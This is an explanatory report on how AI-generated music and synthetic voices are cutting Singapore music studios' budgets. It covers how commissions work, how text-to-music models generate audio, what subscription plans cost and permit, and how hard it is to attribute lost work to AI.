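# Singapore music studios and the switch to AI-generated music and voiceovers

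## What music studios sell and what clients can now generate

On 18 June 2026, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) reported that clients of local music studios were turning to AI-generated music and voiceovers. Some firms said project budgets had fallen by up to 60 per cent (CNA, *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content*, 2026).

These studios sell commissioned music and voiceovers to businesses such as advertising agencies, banks and game developers. Commissioned music is written and recorded for one client, and a voiceover is recorded speech laid over a video, an advertisement, a phone menu or a training course. The public rarely learns who made either, but musicians depend on the work. Edmund Lam is chief executive of the Composers and Authors Society of Singapore (COMPASS), which licenses its members' music and pays them royalties.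 In *Singapore music-makers like Yung Raja and Jack Neo in tune with AI* (2025), an article in The Straits Times, Lam said AI threatens work in background music, gaming, advertising and content scoring, and called these areas "where many local musicians earn essential income".

Clients can now make a version of both the music and the voiceovers themselves. A text-to-music AI model turns a written description, and sometimes lyrics, into finished audio. A synthetic voice is speech that AI generates from a script, using a stock voice or a copy of a real person's voice. How much of a studio's job these tools replace depends on what the job includes.

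### One commission, from brief to licence

Suppose a chain of dessert shops wants a 30-second advertisement with a sung jingle and a spoken voiceover. Its agency sends a studio a brief containing a script or rough cut of the film, a mood, a deadline and a list of where the advertisement will run. The brief often includes a reference track, which is an existing song whose feel the client likes. The studio replies with a quote, usually a single figure that covers several different things.

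A composer first writes a melody short enough to remember, fits the advertiser's name to it and builds a demo with software instruments, so the agency can judge the idea before anyone books a singer. Agencies may want to hear more than one demo, and the fee has to cover the ones they reject.

Once the agency has chosen a demo, an arranger writes out the parts and the studio brings in a singer, perhaps with a guitarist or a small brass section. In a conventional production, this stage can take up much of the budget. COMPASS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Music Creation* (2026), a summary of a segment from the programme *Detik Semasa*, says traditional production needs studio time, instrumentalists, arrangers and extensive recording sessions. For a jingle with a small budget, the composer keeps the demo's software instruments and records only the singer. Composers worked this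 way long before text-to-music models existed.

The voiceover needs its own session. A voice actor reads the script several times while a director asks for a warmer or slower delivery. The actor's fee commonly includes one part for the session and another for the use of the recording. A Singapore campaign may need the same thirty-second script in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, which can mean hiring four actors.

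An engineer then sets the voice louder than the music, evens out the loudness and cuts shorter versions for social media. The client then asks for revisions, such as moving the shop's name two seconds earlier or changing the drums, and the studio has to make each change without altering the rest. Quotes normally include a fixed number of revision rounds, after which the studio charges extra.

The rest of the fee pays for permission to use the music. A recorded jingle has separate rights in the composition and the recording, and the client needs both before the advertisement can run. The licence specifies where the client can use the jingle, in which media and for how long. Some clients prefer a buyout, a single payment that covers the agreed uses. Others pay less at first and pay again if the campaign continues. The studio usually also promises that the melody is original and that the singer,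 musicians and voice actor have agreed to the use, so the client can turn to the studio if someone complains later.

### Library music, the older substitute

Well before AI, clients could save money by licensing library music, which is ready-made tracks from a catalogue, instead of commissioning new ones. The client searches by mood, tempo and length, pays for a licence or a subscription, and has the file the same day. The price is low because hundreds of customers can license the same track, which spreads the cost of making it.

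A client who licenses a library track gives up exclusivity, because a competitor can license the same one. The music will not match the cuts in the film unless an editor trims it, and no catalogue has a song about a specific business, such as the client's dessert shop. Libraries were therefore always strongest in background music for corporate videos and training courses, where nobody needs to remember the tune, and weakest in jingles.

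AI generators compete with music libraries as well as studios for customers. Suno, an American company with one of the best-known text-to-music services, advertises downloads from its paid plans under the heading *Royalty Free Music*, a phrase that library companies have long used for their own product. The American composer Leo Sidran told AFP that clients who once came for original music, "or even music from a library of our work", seem to be using AI instead (Malay Mail, 2025).

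That is a composer's hunch about clients, but it points to a difficulty in counting displacement, meaning paid work that would have gone to people and is done with AI instead. When a generated track replaces a library licence, the studio loses no bookings, and the loss falls on the composers whose music is in the library. A client that drops a commission for a generated track might, in an earlier year, have dropped it for a library track. The studio loses the job either way, but people would have made the library track.

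### How a text-to-music model makes a track

Ten seconds of a digital recording at 16,000 measurements a second, which is modest quality, consists of 160,000 numbers. Generating each one directly would require a great deal of computing, so text-to-music models work on a compressed version of the sound.

Mustango, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a well-documented local example of the method. Melechovsky, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Mustango*, describe a system that begins with an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one squeezes a signal into a compact code and the other rebuilds the signal from that code. The first network converts every training clip into such a code. The training procedure then ruins the code on purpose, adding a little random noise at a time until only noise remains. In symbols, step n of this process is

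zₙ = √(1 − βₙ) · zₙ₋₁ + √βₙ · ε

where z₀ is the clean code, ε is fresh random noise and βₙ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, that grows from one step to the next. The two square roots keep the overall spread of the numbers roughly constant while the music fades out of them.

A third network, the denoiser, receives a noisy code and the clip's written caption, and estimates the noise in the code. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise. This process also links words to sounds. A caption that mentions a slow piano ballad makes some clean codes far more likely than others, so a denoiser that uses the caption makes smaller errors than one that ignores it.

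To make new music, the system runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, and the denoiser removes some of it at each step, 200 times in the Mustango experiments. At each step, the denoiser makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and the system amplifies the difference, with a weight of three, so that the result follows the prompt more closely. The decoding stage then turns the finished code into sound. Mustango took an average of 76 seconds to produce one clip on a single Tesla V100, an older data-centre graphics processor.

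Mustango added musical control to what earlier systems offered. Its denoiser attends to the caption, then to a pattern of beats, then to a chord sequence. When the user supplies no beats or chords, two further models predict them from the caption. To train the system, Melechovsky and colleagues started with MusicCaps, a public collection of about 5,500 ten-second clips with captions. They used software to extract each clip's beats, chords, key and tempo, and added these to the captions as plain sentences. They also made altered copies of the better clips, shifting the pitch by up to three semitones, changing the speed by 5 to 25 per cent, or gradually changing the volume. This produced 52,768 training examples.

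The tests show roughly how closely a model could follow written instructions in 2023. On one test set, Mustango reproduced the requested chord sequence perfectly in about 18 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the medium-sized version of Meta's MusicGen. It matched the requested key about 42 per cent of the time. Four trained musicians rated how well the chords matched the prompt on a seven-point scale, giving Mustango 6.1 and MusicGen 3.0. They rated MusicGen higher on overall musical quality, 5.0 to 4.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four raters is a very small panel, though the automatic measures also favoured Mustango on chords. Even so, an 18 per cent success rate would not satisfy a client who had asked for a specific progression.

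Melechovsky and colleagues list two limits that matter for commercial use. Mustango could produce no more than ten seconds of music, a third of the length of the dessert-shop advertisement. Its chord and key controls also assume Western music and may not suit Indian or Chinese classical styles, which a Singapore festive campaign might well need. Dorien Herremans, one of its developers, told The Straits Times that Mustango is a tool for co-creation and not a replacement for musicians. She also said it was trained only on Creative Commons data, which rights holders release for reuse on stated conditions.

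MusicGen uses a different method. It represents audio as a sequence of tokens, which are small units from a fixed vocabulary of sounds, and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. A decoder then converts the sequence into audio. The choice of method makes little difference to the client, who in both cases enters text and gets a finished recording without needing a score or a separate performance.

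Commercial systems in 2026 can generate music much longer than ten-second clips. ElevenLabs, a voice and music company, offers tracks of up to five minutes at the CD standard of 44,100 audio samples a second. Suno generates whole songs with sung lyrics. It replaced its older models with v6 on 9 September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Suno trained v6 from scratch on data licensed from music companies and on its users' preferences, which it gathers by making two versions of every song and collecting signals about which one the user liked better.

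Editing functions probably matter more to a studio's business than how the music sounds. Film-maker Jack Neo, who wrote lyrics for the Singapore film *I Want To Be Boss* and used AI for most of the music, told The Straits Times in 2025 that he had hoped for full human control over the result, but "in reality, it's not that straightforward". If a model can only regenerate the whole track, a client who dislikes the drums gets a new melody as well. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that v6 users can rework one section or swap a line of lyrics without regenerating the track, and can prompt with audio, images or video as well as text. Even before v6, Suno's *Start making music for free*, its plan page as of June 2026, offered paying users the option to record and use their own voice, as well as stem separation, which splits a song into parts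 such as vocals and drums. With separate stems, an editor can lower the singing under a voiceover.

### Synthetic voices

Speech is easier to generate than music because the script already specifies what the recording must contain. A typical system breaks the text into units of sound, predicts the pitch, timing and tone of each, and generates the audio from those predictions. It can sound like a particular person by using a numerical description of that person's voice, which it derives from recordings. The seller prepares this description in advance for stock voices, while customers who want a cloned voice upload samples of it.

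Clients benefit mainly when they need revisions. If the dessert chain changes a price the day before launch, someone retypes the line and generates it again, whereas a studio would have to call the actor back. Versions in other languages need a translated script but no new casting, though someone who speaks the language has to check how the voice pronounces local names. Sellers increasingly combine speech and music in one product. Fortune (2026) describes the Korean company Supertone, which synthesises and clones voices, and the Singapore start-up Wubble, which planned to add voiceovers from written scripts to its music service.

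### What the tools cost and what they permit

If the dessert-shop client generates twenty versions of the jingle and twenty readings of the voiceover, each thirty seconds long, the advertisement requires ten minutes of music and ten of speech. On 10 November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed the Starter plan at US$6 a month before tax, after a first month at US$1, with about 30 minutes of speech and a commercial licence. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), dated 9 October, allows 17 minutes of music generation a month on the same plan. If speech and music share the same credits, the voiceover would use about a third of the monthly allowance and the jingle about three-fifths, so the job would just fit. At the company's per-minute rates, the music would cost US$1.50 and the speech about US$2.

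Suno's Pro plan costs US$8 a month on yearly billing and US$10 month by month. Its terms have changed since CNA's report. In June 2026 a Pro subscriber could make and download up to 500 songs a month. Since 3 September the plan has included 20 downloads a month, and the more expensive Premier plan 60, as Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) announced in August. A subscriber must use a download on a song before releasing, selling or licensing it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. On monthly billing, the lowest possible cost of a usable song therefore rose from 2 US cents to 50. The change will affect somebody filling a catalogue, but not a client that needs one jingle. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says that users can buy more downloads and that Premier subscribers can export unlimited work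 from Suno Studio, its production software.

These prices, which people quote in arguments about AI and music, can be misleading for a company. ElevenLabs limits its cheaper music plans to individuals and excludes some media from every plan that customers can buy without negotiating.

| Buyer | Plan | Price per month | Permitted commercial use of the music |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | ElevenLabs Starter | US$6 | Online and offline, except film, television, radio and larger commercial games |
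| Firm with fewer than 10 employees | ElevenLabs Scale | US$299 | Same as Starter |
| Firm with fewer than 50 employees | ElevenLabs Business | US$990 | Same as Starter |
| Larger firm | ElevenLabs Enterprise Music Lite | Negotiated | Same as Starter |
| Any firm that needs television or radio | ElevenLabs Enterprise Music | Negotiated | All online and offline media |
| Paying subscriber | Suno Pro | US$8 to US$10 | Songs the subscriber downloads, up to 20 a month |

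The dessert chain probably has more than ten employees. If it has thirty, it needs an ElevenLabs plan costing at least US$990 for the month to make its own jingle, which it may run on Instagram but not on television. A freelancer on a US$6 plan could apparently make the same jingle for the chain, since the current terms permit all commercial use except in the media they list. In November 2025, ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) barred advertising on the Starter, Creator and Pro plans and barred work for corporate clients even on Scale and Business. Within eleven months, the company had allowed online advertising, which is the everyday business of a small music studio, on its cheapest paid plan.

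Suno's terms appear to allow more types of media. Suno's undated help page *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* lists film, television and video games among the permitted uses, but Suno has since replaced its terms of service, so a client planning a television campaign would want to read the new ones. A Remix, Suno's name for a reworking of another user's song, is limited to personal, non-commercial use on every plan, an exception that an agency could miss.

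COMPASS lists what goes into a studio production but gives no prices, so any exact ratio between a Singapore studio's quote and a subscription would be a guess. The ratio hardly matters when the subscription is US$6 or US$10, less than the cost of an hour of one engineer's time, but it matters a good deal at US$990. A firm that wants a single jingle might find a small studio's quote competitive with the US$990 price, particularly once it counts the hours its own staff would spend listening to drafts.

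### What the subscription leaves out

Those staff hours are the first missing item. Somebody has to write the prompt, choose among twenty generated jingles, fit the chosen one to the picture, add the voiceover and cut the short versions. In a commission the studio does this work, and much of its skill lies in knowing which jingle will still sound right after many hearings.

A client can ask a human composer for the feel of a particular hit, and the composer can write something that stays a safe distance from it. ElevenLabs forbids prompts that name any artist, songwriter, song, album, publisher or record label, so the client has to describe the reference track in neutral terms such as tempo, instruments and mood. Composers do this routinely, but most marketing managers do not.

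Clients who generate their own music also take on more legal responsibility. Under the ElevenLabs terms, the customer must review the music for clearance before publishing it and meet any duty to disclose that AI made it. Suno warns that commercial-use rights do not guarantee copyright protection, so whether the dessert chain could stop a rival from copying its jingle depends on national law. A studio's contract would normally settle who owns the tune and who pays if it resembles another one. Cloning a voice also requires the speaker's consent.

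How much a client misses these things depends on the job. A bank launching a national television campaign needs a tune it can own and a supplier that will take responsibility for it, and the self-serve ElevenLabs plans do not cover television. A shop posting a fifteen-second clip for a week needs very little of this, and before AI it would more likely have licensed a library track than hired a singer. Much ordinary studio work, such as online advertisements, corporate videos and training courses, falls between these two cases. Clients for this work used to pay for the whole package and may now decide that they only want the sound.

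## What the studios report, and what their accounts can show

Clients who want only the sound have reason to offer a studio less money. In June 2026 some Singapore firms told CNA that project budgets had fallen by up to 60 per cent. That figure is the upper end of what those firms reported, so it does not show how far budgets fell across the industry.

CNA's summary attributes the figure to "some firms" without giving a number, and "up to" marks the largest fall that any of them reported. If one studio's budgets fell by 60 per cent and those of nine others fell by 10 per cent, the summary would still be accurate, but the average fall would be 15 per cent. The summary also gives no starting date, and a fall since 2025 would mean something different from a fall since 2019.

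A project budget is what one client sets aside for one job, so it can fall sharply while the studio's revenue barely changes. A hypothetical studio with ten clients a month, each paying S$5,000 for one job, earns S$50,000. If one client cuts its budget by 60 per cent and the other nine pay as before, monthly revenue falls by 6 per cent, to S$47,000.

Budget figures can also miss lost work, because a studio learns a client's budget only when the client asks for a quote, and a shop that generates its own jingle never asks. If the studio's S$50,000 came from five jobs at S$8,000 and five at S$2,000, losing the five small clients to AI would cut revenue by a fifth but raise the average budget from S$5,000 to S$8,000. Losing the five large clients instead would cut the average by 60 per cent, even though none of the remaining clients had reduced their budgets. The CNA figure is therefore better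 evidence of pressure on the price of work that studios still get than of work lost to AI.

CNA is also vague about the cause. It reports that studios are under pressure "as clients turn to AI-generated content" and that budgets have fallen "as" AI becomes more common, but "as" can mean either "because" or just "while".

### What a cut of that size does to a studio

A 60 per cent cut across all of a studio's work would still be close to fatal, mainly because of direct costs. In the invented studio, S$2,000 of each S$5,000 job goes on direct costs, which are payments to the singer, the players, the voice actor and any outside engineer. The other S$3,000 goes towards rent, equipment and the owner's pay, so ten jobs a month bring in S$30,000 for those purposes.

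After a 60 per cent cut the fee is S$2,000. The studio would need 25 jobs a month to get its revenue back to S$50,000, and direct costs would take all of it. However much work came in, none of it would pay the rent. More generally, a studio that did n jobs at fee F, with direct costs D on each, and then suffers a proportional cut x, has to do

n × (F − D) / (F(1 − x) − D)

jobs to have the same amount left over. The formula applies only while the new fee is higher than the direct costs. What remains after those costs shrinks faster than the fee does, so the trouble starts well before 60 per cent.

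| Cut in fee | New fee | Left per job after direct costs | Jobs a month to keep revenue at S$50,000 | Jobs a month to keep S$30,000 for overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | S$5,000 | S$3,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 per cent | S$4,000 | S$2,000 | 13 | 15 |
| 40 per cent | S$3,000 | S$1,000 | 17 | 30 |
| 60 per cent | S$2,000 | Nothing | 25 | No number is enough |

A small studio could hardly triple its output to thirty jobs a month, so even a 40 per cent cut would force this owner to work differently. The obvious saving is in direct costs. If the studio keeps the software instruments from the demo, generates the backing vocals and cuts direct costs to S$500, it can charge S$3,500, 30 per cent less than before, and still keep S$3,000 from each job. The singer and the players together lose S$1,500 a job, and a news report about studio budgets would probably leave out this loss.

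The table is also based on the assumption that the studio does the same work for less money. A client who generates the jingle and pays the studio only to record the voiceover and mix the two spends less, but also removes some of the studio's costs. A fall in budgets alone does not show whether the studio is doing the same work or less.

### The view from COMPASS a year earlier

In July 2025, eleven months before the CNA report, Edmund Lam of COMPASS told The Straits Times that generative AI had so far had a "modest" impact on Singapore's music industry. He said local creators had not experienced widespread job displacement or high-profile misuse of their works, and thought this might be because the market is small. He did not expect this to last. The work he listed as threatened, from background music to advertising, makes up much of what a commercial studio sells, so the studios that spoke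 to CNA may have been describing what he had predicted.

The two accounts may also differ because Lam and the studios see and describe different things. COMPASS deals in royalties, which can continue for a while on music already in use after new commissions stop. As a society of composers, it also has no particular reason to hear from voice actors. Lam was talking about jobs disappearing, whereas the studios were talking about shrinking budgets, and budgets can shrink while everybody still has work.

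His explanation based on market size is less convincing. A small market produces few cases to notice, but it does not protect any one studio, because the studio's clients can buy the same US$10 subscription as clients anywhere else.

### Musicians abroad

Most accounts that give names and prices come from outside Singapore. Leo Sidran, the American composer who thought clients were using AI even in place of library music, said that he and his peers had seen a sharp slowdown since late 2024, according to the AFP story in Malay Mail. He gave no figures, but said, "I suspect that AI is a big part of the reason."

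Zhang Guangyi, a Chinese arranger with fifteen years' experience, gives a more specific account in *你单曲循环的歌，正在被300元的AI音乐挤出歌单*, a November 2026 feature on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Zhang rents a 40-square-metre studio in his home town and used to take any work he was offered, including company songs, backing tracks for live shows and wedding commissions. In his best month he arranged 22 pieces. From the autumn of 2024, clients began to object to his quotes. One asked why he still wanted 5,000 yuan (about US$740) when 300 yuan would buy ten AI versions to choose from. He found that most such clients wanted something safe and good enough for a company party or a shopping centre. His income fell by about half each year.

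Zhang says he began using AI himself late in 2025, to lay out the structure and style of a piece before he reworks the details by hand. He says he now works three times as fast, charges 30 per cent less and makes a better profit than two years ago, on fewer jobs. That is possible, since three times the speed at 70 per cent of the price brings in 2.1 times as much per hour worked. But a growing profit does not fit with an income that halves every year, unless the halving has stopped or the profit is per job. The feature is a contributed piece from an account that publishes personal stories, and Zhang's has the neat turn common in such pieces, so the numbers are probably best treated as one man's recollection.

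The same feature describes Xu Jing, a 21-year-old print-shop worker with no musical training who makes songs with AI. A wedding planner paid her 3,000 yuan for a marriage-proposal song, the kind of job Zhang used to do. A person was still paid for the work, so whether this counts as displacement depends on whether the question is about trained arrangers or everyone who sells music.

In *业内称AI抢了很多音乐人饭碗*, a short item for the Chinese newspaper Qilu Evening News, 孙 and 魏 (2026) quote an unnamed songwriter from Shandong province on similar price gaps. The songwriter says a song for online release normally costs several thousand yuan to produce, sometimes more than ten thousand. People who can generate dozens or hundreds of songs a day sell them for a few hundred yuan, or a few tens, and pass them off as original work. A buyer may believe that a person wrote the song, so even an honest client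 may be unable to tell a studio that it lost the job to AI.

Some price comparisons in Chinese reporting exaggerate the gap. 凤凰网's *从"好歌难产"到"噪音过载" AI重塑音乐产业链隐忧浮现* (2026) contrasts 50,000 to 150,000 yuan for a traditional single with 0.1 yuan for a generated song. The first figure covers the whole production of a commercial release, while the second covers only generating a file. Zhang's client expected to pay 300 yuan for ten versions, which would cost about 1 yuan to generate at 0.1 yuan each. Presumably the difference pays whoever writes the prompts and deals with the client.

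The same article offers some support for Lam's list. Wang Xuan, who heads the composition department at the Communication University of China's school of music and recording arts, said AI can most easily replace background music for short videos, low-cost game music and scores for short dramas. Lam had named much the same work a year earlier, in a far smaller market.

According to Chen (2026), in *AI changes the score*, the gross revenue of the Chinese music industry as a whole still rose 5.3 per cent in 2025, to 519 billion yuan, and AI-generated songs reached 36.2 per cent of new releases that year. An arranger's income could halve several times without visibly changing a total that large.

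### Voice actors abroad

Sixth Tone's *The Chinese Voice Actor Forced to Prove He’s Human* follows Shen Anyu, a freelance narrator in Jiangsu province. He had built his income up to about 10,000 yuan (US$1,500) a month, and 30,000 in busy months. By 2024 former clients had replaced him with generated voices, while others offered him a much lower rate to use an AI version of his voice. His household's income no longer covered its living costs.

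The copies have also spread so widely that video platforms flag Shen's real recordings as synthetic and recommend them less, so his clients lose views and money. This gives even clients who specifically want a human narrator a reason to avoid him.

Xu Ziqi, a voice actress, told Sixth Tone that audiobook jobs which once paid at least 80 yuan an hour now attract applicants who will work for half. Messaging groups that used to carry dozens of assignments a day may now carry only a handful over several days. Yet her own income is rising, so rates alone would give much too gloomy a picture of her finances. She had moved from audiobooks into dubbing ultrashort dramas, serials with very short episodes that people mostly watch on phones, and she now expects AI to reach that work too.

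In the Philippines, the voice artist Inka Magnaye spoke out in October 2026 after her mother lost a voiceover job to AI (Brosas, 2026, *Inka Magnaye speaks out after mom loses voice-over job to AI*). The complaint concerns a single job and comes from the daughter of the person who lost it.

### Who gets interviewed

Reporters covering studios under pressure look for owners who have lost work, so they are less likely to feature owners whose clients stayed. Owners who closed down are hard to find. Those who do speak may have reasons to overstate or understate the effect of AI. Blaming AI for lost work is more comfortable than crediting a competitor's better work, but a studio that publicly admits to cutting its rates by 60 per cent invites its remaining clients to ask for the same. The bias could therefore run in either direction, and correcting for it would require knowing how many studios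 saw no change or preferred not to talk.

The foreign accounts are somewhat stronger evidence because their timing is similar. Shen was losing clients by 2024, Zhang's clients began to haggle that autumn, and Sidran dates the slowdown to the last months of 2024. The three men do different work in two countries and spoke to different reporters. A shared cause seems likely, and AI is the obvious candidate, but three people are too few to rule out coincidence.

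### How a seller learns why a client left

The accounts differ a good deal in how the speaker knows why work was lost. In NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026), a survey by an American voice actors' association, actors gave three ways they had found out that a synthetic voice had replaced them: a client told them, the work stopped with little or no notice, or they came across a synthetic version of their own voice. An actor whose work stops without explanation has to guess at the cause.

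Ciya Liu, a Chinese dubber who also spoke to Sixth Tone, heard from a client why the work was ending. The production company told its freelance dubbers to accept a 10 per cent pay cut or wait longer for their money. It also indicated that this would be their last job together, because it was moving to AI-produced dramas. This is probably the clearest case of displacement among these accounts, since the client itself gave the reason and had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it.

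Zhang also heard about AI from clients who were bargaining with him. A client who mentions a 300-yuan AI arrangement may be ready to buy one or may only want a discount. If Zhang grants the discount, AI has lowered his fee, but a person still does the work. Some of the fall that studios reported to CNA could come from discounts like this.

Asking the client does not always settle the matter. Lindman, an American voice artist who records for political campaigns, checked with consultants and media people and was told it was "just not busy right now", according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Stokes Concerns Among Political Voiceover Talent*. They may have been right, but they may also have been using AI for demos, as Lindman suggested, and found it awkward to say so to someone they had worked with for two decades.

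### Other reasons for smaller budgets

Lisa Ristau closed Impressive Talent, the American voice agency she launched in 2017, and gave several reasons in Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame*. Pay rates had been falling steadily, payments arrived very late, and productions were moving abroad, where brands could pay less. Clients were also switching to AI voices, especially for demo versions of advertisements. Actors who voice a demo sometimes get the final advertisement too, so they can lose more than the demo fee. Ristau called AI "a big factor". A statement that her agency closed as clients turned to AI would be true, but it would leave out the other causes.

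Singapore's film production companies have budget problems too, and one of them has explained these problems without mentioning AI. Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore studios band together to beat budget crunch for brands and agencies* describes a partnership in which three companies share their crew contacts, studio space and equipment. "Production budgets are getting tighter," said Jerry Koedding, founder of Wave Films, one of the three. The sector also faces cost pressure and growing competition from neighbouring markets.

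This is relevant to music studios because music is often one item in a film's budget. If an agency has 30 per cent less to spend on a whole advertisement, the composer will probably get less too, whether or not anyone uses Suno. But AI may also be why the budget is smaller, if the client has heard that it makes production cheap.

In-house work is another possible explanation, but it is becoming difficult to separate from AI. A company that wanted to make its own audio used to need an employee who could compose, or at least an editor and a library subscription. Anand Roy of the Singapore start-up Wubble told Fortune that "the entire audio content workflow for a business" could sit on his platform once it added voiceovers. A client that signs up might truthfully tell its old studio that it has taken the work in-house, even though AI now does it.

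Conversely, a studio that hears an unfamiliar backing track on a former client's video may assume that AI made it, when the client actually licensed it from a music library.

Work may also have moved to other suppliers. In CNA's *As generative AI ads flood Singapore market* (2026), published in August, creative agencies that offer AI content reported a sharp rise in demand over the previous six months, a period that includes June, when the studios complained. The agencies have a commercial interest in reporting high demand, so their account needs the same caution as the studios'. If both accounts are accurate, some clients still pay outside suppliers for advertisements but have changed which suppliers they use.

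Finally, a studio may lose work because the production that would have ordered the music or voices is never made. PBS, citing Chinese media, reported that the number of live-action short dramas in China fell by about 75 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. If an AI-generated series replaced a live-action one, then AI displaced the dubber, even though no producer ever compared a synthetic voice with a human one. If the producer dropped the series because too few people were watching, AI may have had nothing to do with the lost work.

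### Records that would separate the causes

The studios' own records could provide part of the answer. They would need to include every quote over several years, accepted or not, with the type of job, the fee, the direct costs and any reason the client gave for saying no. Revenue is the number of jobs multiplied by the average fee, so the accepted quotes would show whether a studio had lost jobs or was earning less on each. The rejected quotes would show clients who asked for a price and then went elsewhere, but not clients who stopped asking.

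The clients hold the rest, and each explanation would leave a different trace in their files.

| Explanation | What to look for in the client's records |
|---|---|
| AI replaced the studio | A similar number of advertisements, with AI-generated audio in the finished files and a subscription or an AI agency's invoice |
| The client used AI as a bargaining point | The same studio doing the same work for a lower fee |
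| Production budgets tightened | Cuts of similar size to filming, editing and music |
| Library music replaced the commission | A licence for a catalogue track |
| Staff took over the work without AI | Employees' hours spent composing, recording or editing |
| A cheaper studio won the job | An invoice from that studio |
| The client advertised less | Fewer finished advertisements |

Few clients would show their records to a former supplier. Studios could still learn something by pooling their quotes and comparing work that AI can easily replace with work that it cannot. They could reasonably compare online advertisements with television campaigns, because the ElevenLabs plans that clients can buy without negotiating exclude television.

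Suppose, again with invented numbers, that average fees fell by 50 per cent for online work and 20 per cent for television work between 2023 and 2026. Tighter budgets and a weak economy should affect both, so the 20 per cent fall is an estimate of the effect of everything other than AI. The remaining 30 percentage points are a rough estimate of AI's effect on online fees.

That estimate would be too low if television clients were also using AI, either through other services or to bargain for lower fees. It would be too high if online fees had already been falling faster than television fees for an older reason, such as competition from library music. To check, the studios would need price quotes from well before 2023, when commercial text-to-music models were not yet a serious option for their clients.

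## How clients and studios have changed what they do

Few studios or clients would publish such records, but some have changed their habits publicly. A case counts as displacement if somebody would otherwise have paid a person to do the work. That is usually a matter of judgement, since nobody can rerun the job without AI.

### Advertisements made with AI

Singapore's AI content agencies told CNA in August 2026 that demand had risen sharply, but the market could still be small. An agency that goes from two AI advertisements a month to eight has quadrupled its business, yet six extra jobs a month would barely affect the city's music studios.

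Dear.AI, a Singapore start-up, generates whole commercials, including the locations and performers, so nobody has to organise a shoot, as Lui reported in *From dog barks to digital sets* (2025). Its clients could still commission a jingle from human musicians, but an agency that sells speed has a reason to generate the soundtrack too, since waiting for a singer would delay the commercial.

Savings on visuals may also change what clients expect to pay for sound. Ervin Han, who heads the Singapore animation studio Robot Playground Media, told Lui that about 17 artists had made a Coca-Cola commercial with AI in three weeks. Han guessed that a conventional version of that quality would have needed at least three times the staff and up to six months. If everyone worked full time throughout, the AI version took about 51 weeks of labour and the conventional one would have taken roughly 1,300. Crews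 rarely work that way, so the real saving was probably much smaller, but even a fraction of it would give clients a reason to question a music quote at the old price.

Experts also warned in CNA's August report that poorly made AI advertisements could backfire on brands and agencies. Sabine Benoit, a marketing professor at Singapore Management University (SMU), said mediocre advertising irritates people whether or not AI made it. According to SMU, she added that using AI can suggest a company made little effort, but that consumers are unlikely to think less of the company just for using AI. Benoit attributed some of the "fairly mediocre" work to companies still learning the tools. If she is right, the AI agencies will improve with practice, and studios cannot count on disappointed clients coming back.

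Survey figures from DoubleVerify, which checks the quality of online advertising for brands, fit her view. *National Day 2026 gave AI a reality check* (Marketing-Interactive, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of Singapore consumers said low-quality AI advertising would worsen their view of a brand, while 25 per cent said it would improve it. For AI advertising that seemed professionally produced, 18 per cent said it would worsen their view and 45 per cent said it would improve it. Without the same question about bad advertisements made by people, the survey mostly shows that people prefer good advertisements. The exact numbers may also be unreliable, because it is odd that a quarter of respondents would think better of a brand for low-quality advertising.

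Whether these advertisements displace musicians probably depends on the client. A bank that moves a campaign to an AI agency would otherwise have paid for music, while a noodle stall making its first video would more likely have had no advertisement.

### Jack Neo's songs

Jack Neo, whom Lui describes as Singapore's most commercially successful film-maker, set his lyrics to AI-generated music in *I Want To Be Boss*. The comedy-drama, about a restaurant owner who buys an AI robot servant, opened in January 2025.

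He later told the Singapore daily Lianhe Zaobao that someone who had written lyrics used to need a composer, then an arranger, then a recording session, and that AI now skips those steps (*梁志强写爱国歌曲 AI唱出国民心声*, 2026). Composing, arranging and recording make up most of what a music studio sells.

The AI-generated songs in Neo's film probably replaced a human commission, since the film needed songs and a director of Neo's standing could presumably have paid for them. This is the clearest public example from Singapore. It is uncertain how much paid work was lost, because Neo might have used fewer songs at a composer's price, and the generated music was arguably part of the attraction in a film about AI.

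In July 2025 Neo was also planning an AI-composed birthday song with the karaoke chain HaveFun, for the song library at the chain's outlets, according to The Straits Times. This resembles an ordinary studio job, writing a tune for a business. But a karaoke chain can use the familiar birthday song, so HaveFun might not have ordered a new one at full price.

By contrast, musicians probably lost little work to Neo's National Day songs. He posted *We Are Singapore* on social media in August 2025 and *Singapore is Already 61* a year later. Both seem to have been his own projects, with no client who would otherwise have hired a studio.

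The songs show what work remains for the person using the tool. Lim, in *Jack Neo uses AI to create SG60 song with AI image*, reported that the 2025 song took about a month, including two to three weeks for the lyrics. The hardest part after that was choosing among many versions that all sounded good. Neo said in AsiaOne's *Jack Neo releases National Day song composed by AI* (2026) that the 2026 song went much faster. But he told Lianhe Zaobao the same day that he had spent a long time adjusting the tune, because the AI sometimes did not follow instructions. He also said in that interview that he had been fairly lucky this time and that a song can take as little as two hours. These remarks are hard to turn into one consistent estimate.

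Neo chose the musical direction himself. Patriotic songs tend to have a standard, forceful rhythm, and he asked for a lyrical melody as a contrast. He also refuses to generate lyrics with AI because he thinks they "are all in the same style".

Neo prompted the model for the 2026 song himself, so being expert in AI would not have given a composer any more work on it. This suggests that AI can also replace people who know how to use it, although Neo said in 2025 that it would replace only those who do not.

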